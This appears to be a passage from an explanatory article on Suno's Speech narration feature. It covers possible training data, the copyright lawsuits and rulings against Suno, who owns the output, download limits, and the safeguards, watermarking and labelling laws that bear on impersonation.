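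Suno would also need to know whether Speech leads to subscriptions or use that it wouldn't otherwise get. Suno's keenest users are the most likely to try a new feature, so people who try Speech would probably stay subscribed longer than other users even if Speech had no effect. Suno could avoid this bias by hiding Speech from a random group of new users, then comparing them with the other new users on how many subscribed, how long they stayed and how many songs they made.

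Raising Suno's annual recurring revenue by 10% from its February level, or $30 million, would take 250,000 additional Pro subscribers, each paying $10 a month, or $120 a year. Because Speech is available on the free plan, it can contribute only if it leads free users to upgrade or paying users to stay.

Suno has not published usage, retention or revenue figures for Speech. Its last company-wide subscriber and revenue figures predate Voices, v6 and Speech, and new figures would combine the effects of all three.

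## What was Speech trained on, and who owns what it makes?

Suno has not said which recordings it used to train Speech. Brody didn't mention training data, ownership or downloads in the launch post. Suno's help pages on rights and downloads discuss songs, and its current terms took effect on 3 September 2026, four weeks before Speech was released. The best available evidence is what Suno has said about its song models, but those statements don't cover recordings of people talking, which a narration model would need most.

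### Licensed music and v6

In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe*, Brody said Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its earlier models. He listed the sources as recordings licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, data from users, and what the team had learned about users' tastes. He said none of the data came from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which of its music to provide, and Suno had only begun adding BMG's.

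Speech may well have been trained on that data too, because Suno was testing Speech in September, the month Shulman promised to "move Suno entirely onto the v6 generation". In its 2025 settlement with Warner, Suno had agreed to retire its earlier models, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Training a new model on the old scraped recordings would have been risky so soon after Shulman's promise.

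But Shulman was writing about music models, and songs are a poor source of narration. Record catalogues include some rap, comedy and spoken introductions, though probably not enough to teach a model how an unhurried older woman with an Irish accent reads to a child. Suno might have licensed or commissioned other voice recordings, or used openly licensed audiobooks.

Suno could also have trained Speech on recordings from its users. Its terms let it train models on whatever users submit, without asking again. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data used for v6 was a record of which of two versions people preferred, not audio they had uploaded. It has not said the same about Speech.

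### The leaked code and the podcasts

A hacker who broke into Suno's systems gave journalists source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in the code list nine music datasets, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The datasets total about 382,000 hours of audio, or nearly 44 years, though some recordings may be counted more than once.

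The code also collected podcasts through RSS feeds, the public lists of episodes that podcast apps read. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno's AI music was really built* gives the target as 420,000 podcasts and roughly a million hours of speech, more than twice the amount of music in those nine datasets. Suno also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs to get clean voices.

The million hours was a target, and neither article establishes how much Suno downloaded or which model it trained on that audio. Bark is one candidate, since Suno released it in 2023 and training it required speech in 13 languages. The song models are another, because training on speech might help a model pronounce lyrics. However, according to a comment in one file, Suno would filter out anything that wasn't music, so the song models may not have been trained on the podcasts.

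Have I Been Pwned, a website that tracks data breaches, dates the break-in to November 2025, ten months before Speech came out. The leak shows that Suno wanted a huge collection of spoken voices, but it happened too early to show whether Suno used one for Speech.

### What a music licence covers

Suppose a podcaster reads a chapter of a living novelist's book over a theme tune. The podcaster normally owns the recording, the novelist owns the words and the composer owns the tune. If the podcaster hired a narrator, the narrator's contract may also restrict what others can do with the performance. Warner, BMG and Believe can't license any of these parts unless they own them, and the tune is the part they are most likely to own.

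Even within music, one licence rarely covers both a song and its recording. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno over the songs themselves. A record company that owns only a recording of "Forever Young" couldn't have settled that claim for the songwriters.

If Suno trained Speech on podcasts, its music deals probably didn't cover that, and it would need separate licences or a legal exception. Podcasters publish their episodes for any app to download, so Suno usually wouldn't have had to bypass any technical protection. But permission to listen to an episode doesn't necessarily include permission to train a model on it.

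### The American lawsuits

The known suits against Suno concern music and musicians. Universal, Sony and Warner sued in Massachusetts in June 2024, naming 560 recordings as examples. Warner settled in November 2025 and licensed music to Suno on terms that remain largely secret. Universal and Sony continued their suit and in August 2026 added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.

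The labels also tried to add 61,026 works to the case, but the judge refused and suggested a separate suit. They filed it on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They say they identified these recordings after getting access to Suno's training data. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a recording, damages could reach about $9 billion, compared with $84 million for the original 560 recordings.

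In its answer to the second suit on 20 October, Suno admitted using a program called YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube for training but denied that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It also accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that ten days later Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until a fair use decision in the first. No such decision appears to have come by early December.

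The second suit could affect Speech because it also challenges v6. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*. They allege that Suno copied their recordings into its old models, then trained v6 on those models' output using knowledge distillation, a method in which a new model learns to reproduce the behaviour of an older one.

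Suno says its user data consists only of preferences, but that doesn't fully answer this. A model can't learn from someone's preference for one of two songs without some information about how the songs sounded, and Suno's old models made both. Suno could therefore have trained v6 on generated songs without using anyone's uploads. It is harder to say how much of Universal's and Sony's music would carry over into v6 that way, and the labels would have to show that it amounts to infringement.

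The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have also brought a claim accusing Suno of exploiting their identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A licence for recordings wouldn't necessarily settle that claim, and a narrator whose voice Speech resembled might bring a similar one.

### Fair use

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market.

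Suno's main defense is the purpose of any copying, which it says happened in a back-end process the public never sees, in order to make a new product. It also cites rulings in book cases involving Anthropic and Meta, in which judges found that training could be transformative, according to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony's Bid*. A transformative use gives the original a new purpose instead of replacing it. Anthropic now cites the ruling in its own case, *Bartz*, to defend itself against music companies, Fortune (2026) reports, so other courts may also have to decide how far the reasoning extends to songs.

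According to *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), Universal and Sony emphasise the market, saying that Suno's songs are saturating it and competing directly with the recordings Suno copied. They also cite a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new uploads in July 2026.

The labels also argue that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that a market for training licences exists. This is partly circular, since Suno would owe the labels for lost licence fees only if it needed a licence. But the deals weaken any argument that licensing music for AI is impractical.

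How Suno obtained the recordings may also matter. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the labels' claims about YouTube could make Suno's fair use defense easier to defeat. The labels also allege that Suno committed a separate violation by bypassing YouTube's protection, so Suno could lose on that claim even if it wins on training.

A ruling on songs wouldn't settle the law on spoken audio. If Suno trained Speech on podcasts, someone who records meditations could argue that Speech competes with the recordings it was trained on. The host of a political interview show would find it harder to show that Speech had drawn listeners away.

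### The Munich ruling

GEMA won its case against Suno at the Munich Regional Court on 31 July 2026. The case concerned six well-known songs in the training data of two older models, v3.5 and v4. GEMA entered the lyrics, title and a style for each song, without describing the melody or harmony, and the models returned recognisable parts of the originals. GEMA repeated its prompts between four and 176 times per song, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

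The court concluded that the models had memorised the songs and therefore contained copies of them. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. The judges held that this exception covers preparing recordings for analysis but not keeping the songs inside a model. They also held that Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's protection.

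The German court also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls the decision the first by a European court on AI training in the US. The decision isn't final and doesn't bind the judge in Massachusetts.

To use the same reasoning against Speech, a rightsholder would probably have to get it to reproduce a protected work, which is more likely to happen in the music than in the narration. For example, a user could type the lyrics of "Forever Young" and ask for a reading over 1980s synthesisers. This request would closely resemble GEMA's prompts, and the original tune might appear under the voice. Suno says it screens lyrics for unauthorised use, which could block the request. A podcaster would have more trouble making a claim, because users normally supply the words and copyright doesn't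 protect the sound of a voice.

### Who owns a poem read by Speech?

Suppose the parent turns the lighthouse story into a poem and has Speech read it over piano. Part 2 of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, addresses most of the questions this raises. It concludes that copyright protects what a person wrote, even inside a work that AI helped make, but not the parts the AI created on its own.

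The parent still owns the poem after Speech reads it aloud. The report gives a comparable example, in which the artist Kris Kashtanova put a drawing into an image generator. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the finished picture and excluded what the software had added. However, Suno's terms give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use everything users submit or generate, including for training, so the parent can't later withdraw the poem from Suno.

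The generated voice probably has no copyright owner in the United States. The parent asked for an older woman with an Irish accent, but Speech determined how she stressed each word. The Copyright Office found that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to count as the author. The same reasoning applies to the piano. A person who edits the audio creatively or arranges it with other material may own that contribution.

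This matters if somebody copies the track. If a stranger posts all of it, the parent has a claim because the stranger has copied their poem. But a stranger who extracts only the piano and uses it in an advertisement has probably taken nothing the parent owns. And if the parent typed only "a bedtime story about a lighthouse cat" and let the software write the story, anyone may be free to copy the whole track.

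Anyone can have Speech read William Blake's "The Tyger", which is long out of copyright. Using a living poet's work generally requires permission, at least if the user shares the recording. American law lets musicians record covers of released songs for a set fee, but it has no equivalent for poems.

Suno makes users responsible for the text they submit. They promise that its use won't violate anyone else's rights, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. That applies even to text messages from friends, which Suno's staff have turned into dramatic readings. A friend who writes a long, funny message normally owns its copyright, though a message as short as "running late" isn't protected.

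### Free and paid accounts

In its terms, Suno assigns Pro and Premier subscribers whatever rights it owns in the output they generate, but warns that the output may not be protected by copyright. These terms probably cover Speech, because they refer to "Output" rather than only to songs.

PCAM's *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* calls the assignment meaningless in practice, since Suno can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. That is a fair criticism of Brody's claim that paying subscribers "own" the music they generate. But the assignment could still matter in countries that protect works without a human author. Suno also lets subscribers sell their songs without giving it a share, according to its page *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* Under the September terms, other rightsholders may still be able to collect money when a track appears on another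 platform.

Suno's pages are inconsistent about when commercial rights begin. That help page grants them for songs made while subscribed, but Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) ties them to songs downloaded on a paid plan. A podcaster who wants to use Speech for an introduction should therefore be subscribed both when making the track and when downloading it.

Downloads from a free account are for personal use only. Ownership of the output is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the September terms removed provisions about free accounts, but a model wrote that summary and nobody checked it. Either way, the parent would own a poem written without AI.

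### Do the download limits apply to Speech?

Suno has not said whether its download limits apply to Speech, but they probably do. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, published before Speech existed, applies the limits to "all music on Suno" and counts them in songs. A Speech track contains original music, and Suno has announced no exemption for it. A song uses one download whatever the file format, and its stems don't count separately.

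If Speech tracks count the same way, a parent on the Pro plan who makes a story every night could download 20 of them in a 30-day month. The other ten would still play in the app, and Suno sells extra downloads. Premier subscribers can download without limit from Studio, but Suno has not said whether Studio accepts Speech tracks.

Recording the story as it plays to get around the limit would break Suno's terms. They prohibit copying any output except through Suno's own download tools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. That rule would apply even if the parent wrote every word.

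## What prevents Speech from being used to imitate or mislead?

The main obstacle to imitating someone with Speech is that users describe the voice in words and, as far as Suno has said, can't supply a recording. Suno's general rules also forbid impersonation and deceptive audio. But Brody mentions no safeguards in the launch post, and Suno has not said whether Speech tracks carry a mark identifying them as synthetic. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly documented a case of Speech being used to impersonate or defraud anyone.

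### A described voice and a copied voice

The description "an older woman, unhurried, with an Irish accent" fits many people. A model given that description produces one matching voice, which normally belongs to nobody. A voice clone is made from a recording of a particular person and is meant to reproduce whatever makes that person recognisable.

Other companies treat copying a voice and designing one as different functions. OpenAI lets developers create a voice from a written prompt, and its example describes a calm, reassuring adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch. Google's *Voice replication* covers copying a speaker's voice, and a separate guide covers designing a new one.

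Suppose the parent wants the lighthouse story in the voice of the child's grandmother. Describing her age and accent would produce an older Irish woman's voice, but not hers. Giving her name wouldn't help either, because the model has almost certainly never learned to connect it with a voice. A famous actor's name might work if the training data included recordings labelled with it.

A voice generated from a description can still resemble a real person's, and that person's consent may still be needed even if no recording of them was used. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired a former backing singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial after Midler declined to take part. A US appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California, although nobody had copied a recording of Midler.

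### What Suno blocks and forbids

Brody told Axios in September that Suno still blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist. Shulman (2026) said in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno replaces the artist's name in the prompt with a description of musical characteristics. He also said Suno left artist names out of its training data labels. That should make it harder for a model to connect a name with a voice.

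Both accounts concern songs. If Speech uses the same filter, a request for a famous singer to read a poem would produce a voice of the same general type. A filter built for musicians might miss politicians, actors and newsreaders, whose voices would be more useful in a fake announcement. A Suno help page warns that naming any famous person, not just a musician, can make a request fail. That suggests a wider filter, but the page is at least a year older than Speech.

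Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) are broad enough to cover Speech. They prohibit impersonation, deceptive audio presented as real, using a real person's voice or likeness without permission, and sharing someone's private information without consent. A user might therefore break the rules by publicly posting a dramatic reading of a friend's text message that mentions the friend's health, even if the reading would be a harmless joke between the two of them.

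A user could mislead listeners without imitating anyone, for example by having an invented narrator read a false news report over urgent strings. Suno screens uploads and lyrics for copies of existing work, with help from outside companies such as Audible Magic and Musixmatch. That screening wouldn't catch a false report the user had written from scratch.

Suno would have to find such a track through its automated systems, its moderators or a report from a user. Suno's *Safety Center* lists report buttons on clips, comments and profiles. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and users can appeal. Shulman says Suno may refer serious cases to the authorities. Reports work best for public tracks, since a recording sent privately may reach only the person it is meant to deceive.

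### The identity check in Voices

Suno does have a check against copying other people's voices, but it belongs to Voices, the feature for making songs in one's own voice. Suno's *Voices* sets out the procedure:

1. The user records or uploads between 15 seconds and four minutes of audio, or picks a Suno song that already contains their voice. If there is music in the recording, Suno separates the vocal from it.
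2. Suno displays a short phrase, and the user reads it aloud.
3. Software compares this spoken recording with the singing to confirm that both come from the same person. It also checks that the user said the displayed words.
4. The user ticks a box confirming that they have the rights to the voice, then saves it.

The phrase is random, according to The Decoder's *Suno 5.5 lets users sing their own AI-generated songs*. This makes the check harder to pass with an existing recording of someone else, which is unlikely to contain those words.

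Suno has not explained how it compares the recordings. A common method uses a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents the speaker. If the lists are *a* and *b*, then

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|),

and the software accepts the user if the result is above some threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. Comparing singing with speech is harder than comparing two spoken recordings, since people change their pitch and stretch their vowels when they sing. Suno has published no error rates. Suno's *Voices FAQ* tells people who fail to read clearly in a quiet place, so some genuine users evidently do fail.

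Suno's terms are stricter than its voice check. According to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, which reproduces the clause, users may create a voice model only of their own voice, and Suno can remove one that it decides is someone else's. The grandmother could pass the check by singing and reading the phrase on the parent's account, but the parent would still be breaking the terms, so the grandmother would need her own account.

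Consent also becomes less clear after the voice is saved. Voices are private by default, as Music Business Worldwide reports, and only the account holder can generate new songs with one. But if the owner shares a song and allows remixes, other users' versions can contain the voice, singing words the owner may not have been willing to sing. The owner can prevent this by turning off remixing.

A data breach that exposes voice recordings is also hard to remedy, because people can't change their voices as they would a password. A breach in November 2025 exposed the personal information of more than 55 million Suno users, but it happened four months before Voices launched, so it can't have included recordings made for the feature.

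Speech is not known to use the check and, as Brody describes it, has no recording to check. If Suno later lets people narrate in their own voices, it could reuse the check, which would probably be more accurate when comparing speech with speech.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Blocking names and checking voices happen before a track exists. Watermarks, fingerprints and metadata help people identify it afterwards.

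| Method | What it adds or stores | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A faint pattern within the sound | Anyone with the matching detector |
| Fingerprint | A summary of the track in a database, with no change to the sound | Anyone with access to the database |
| Metadata | A note in the file about its origin | Anyone whose software reads the format |

In a simple watermark, software takes the samples *x* of a track and adds a secret pattern *w* of +1s and −1s, scaled by a small number *α*:

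*y* = *x* + *αw*

The detector multiplies *y* by the same pattern, sample by sample, and averages the results. The watermark contributes exactly *α* to this average, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The voice and piano contribute a random remainder of about *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is their typical amplitude and *n* is the number of samples.

Suppose *α* is 1% of *σ*, or 40 dB quieter than the track. One second of audio at 48,000 samples a second leaves a remainder of about 0.46% of *σ*. The watermark is only about twice as large as that remainder, so the detector could be wrong. The 25-second lighthouse story has 1.2 million samples, so the remainder falls to 0.09% of *σ* and the watermark is about eleven times as large. Modern systems usually use neural networks to hide and read the pattern, but they still need a detector that matches the watermark.

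A fingerprint is a summary of the finished track, such as a record of which frequencies are strongest at each moment. Software later identifies a track by matching its fingerprint against a database, so it can recognise only tracks that somebody has already added.

On 6 August, Shulman promised that Suno would adopt both technologies "in the coming weeks" to work with distribution platforms on fraud and misuse. He also said Suno was starting to roll out tools that follow emerging industry standards, so that people could identify its songs elsewhere. He mentioned new transparency safeguards again when he introduced v6 in September, but didn't name watermarking. In its release notes through late November, Suno hasn't announced that either technology is in use.

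The August promise was about songs. Software can mark or summarise a narrated track as easily as a sung one, so it would be odd to leave Speech out, but Suno has not publicly confirmed that the promise covers it.

The planned tools also seem aimed mainly at people who upload AI songs in bulk and use bots to play them for royalties (Gil, 2026, *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs*). One man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way. A detector shared with streaming services would help them catch such schemes, but it would do little for someone who receives a suspicious recording in a message unless Suno also lets the public use it.

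### How well do people and software recognise synthetic voices?

Listeners are not very good at detecting cloned voices. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was synthetic, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

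*Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with synthetic voices that weren't copies of a particular person. Listeners heard 40 human and 40 synthetic voices. They judged 62% of the human voices, 58% of the clones and 41% of the other synthetic voices to be human. The last group is the closest to what Speech makes, so Speech's narrators might be easier to recognise as synthetic than clones are. But voice generators have improved since then, and neither study put music under the voices. Music might cover small faults in a voice, but it wouldn't hide an accent that changes from British to Australian.

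Automatic detectors can also be less accurate on audio with music. In *SingFake* (2023), Zang, Zhang and colleagues collected about 29 hours of real songs and 29 hours of songs with faked vocals. Four detectors trained on ordinary speech did far worse on the songs than on speech. Training them on songs helped considerably, but they were still less accurate on unfamiliar singers, languages and musical styles. Narration is closer to ordinary speech than singing is, so the drop in accuracy might be smaller for Speech. No published test appears to give a detection rate for Speech or any similar model.

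### Labelling laws

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirement. Under Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies that provide synthetic audio generators must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The Act also covers American companies that offer their systems in the EU.

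In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until February 2027 to add the marking, and negotiators appear to have brought that deadline forward to 2 December 2026. Speech was released in October, so it shouldn't qualify for the extension. Suno might argue that Speech is only a new function of its older service, but on the shorter timetable the extension would still have ended three days ago.

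Shulman wrote in August that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose, but Article 50 requires Suno to include a mark that software can detect. Suno doesn't have to include an audible announcement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act separately requires users to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as generated or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A company that uses Speech to make an advertisement with a narrator who could pass for a well-known actor would have to disclose that the audio is artificial. A less intrusive notice is enough for obvious satire or fiction. The parent does not have this duty, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A podcaster whose invented narrator resembles no real person probably doesn't have it either.

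California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on the same day as Article 50. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, which almost certainly includes Suno, given its two million paying subscribers. The act requires a hidden disclosure in generated audio and a free tool the public can use to check whether a recording came from the company's system. Suno mentions no such tool in its August announcement or its release notes.

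Platforms add their own rules. In its *Impersonation policy*, YouTube asks creators to disclose content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered, and warns that disclosure doesn't entitle them to impersonate anyone. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube may remove the content or stop sharing advertising revenue with them. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a creator can't change the AI label on a file with C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin. If Suno put this metadata in Speech files, YouTube could label them without relying on the uploader, but Suno has not named the standards it is following.

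### How large is the risk?

The design of Speech is better evidence of safety than two months without a documented case of misuse, because victims may not know which tool made a recording. A criminal who wants to pose as a relative on the phone needs that person's voice and a way to answer questions. Speech reads a fixed script in a voice generated from a description, and its background music would make a fake call for help unconvincing to most people.

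False or manipulative recordings for social media are a more plausible misuse, because music is normal there and the narrator doesn't need to sound like a specific person. For example, an invented charity worker could read an appeal for an invented child over sad music. Neither a name filter nor a voice check would stop that, so Suno would have to rely on moderation and user reports.
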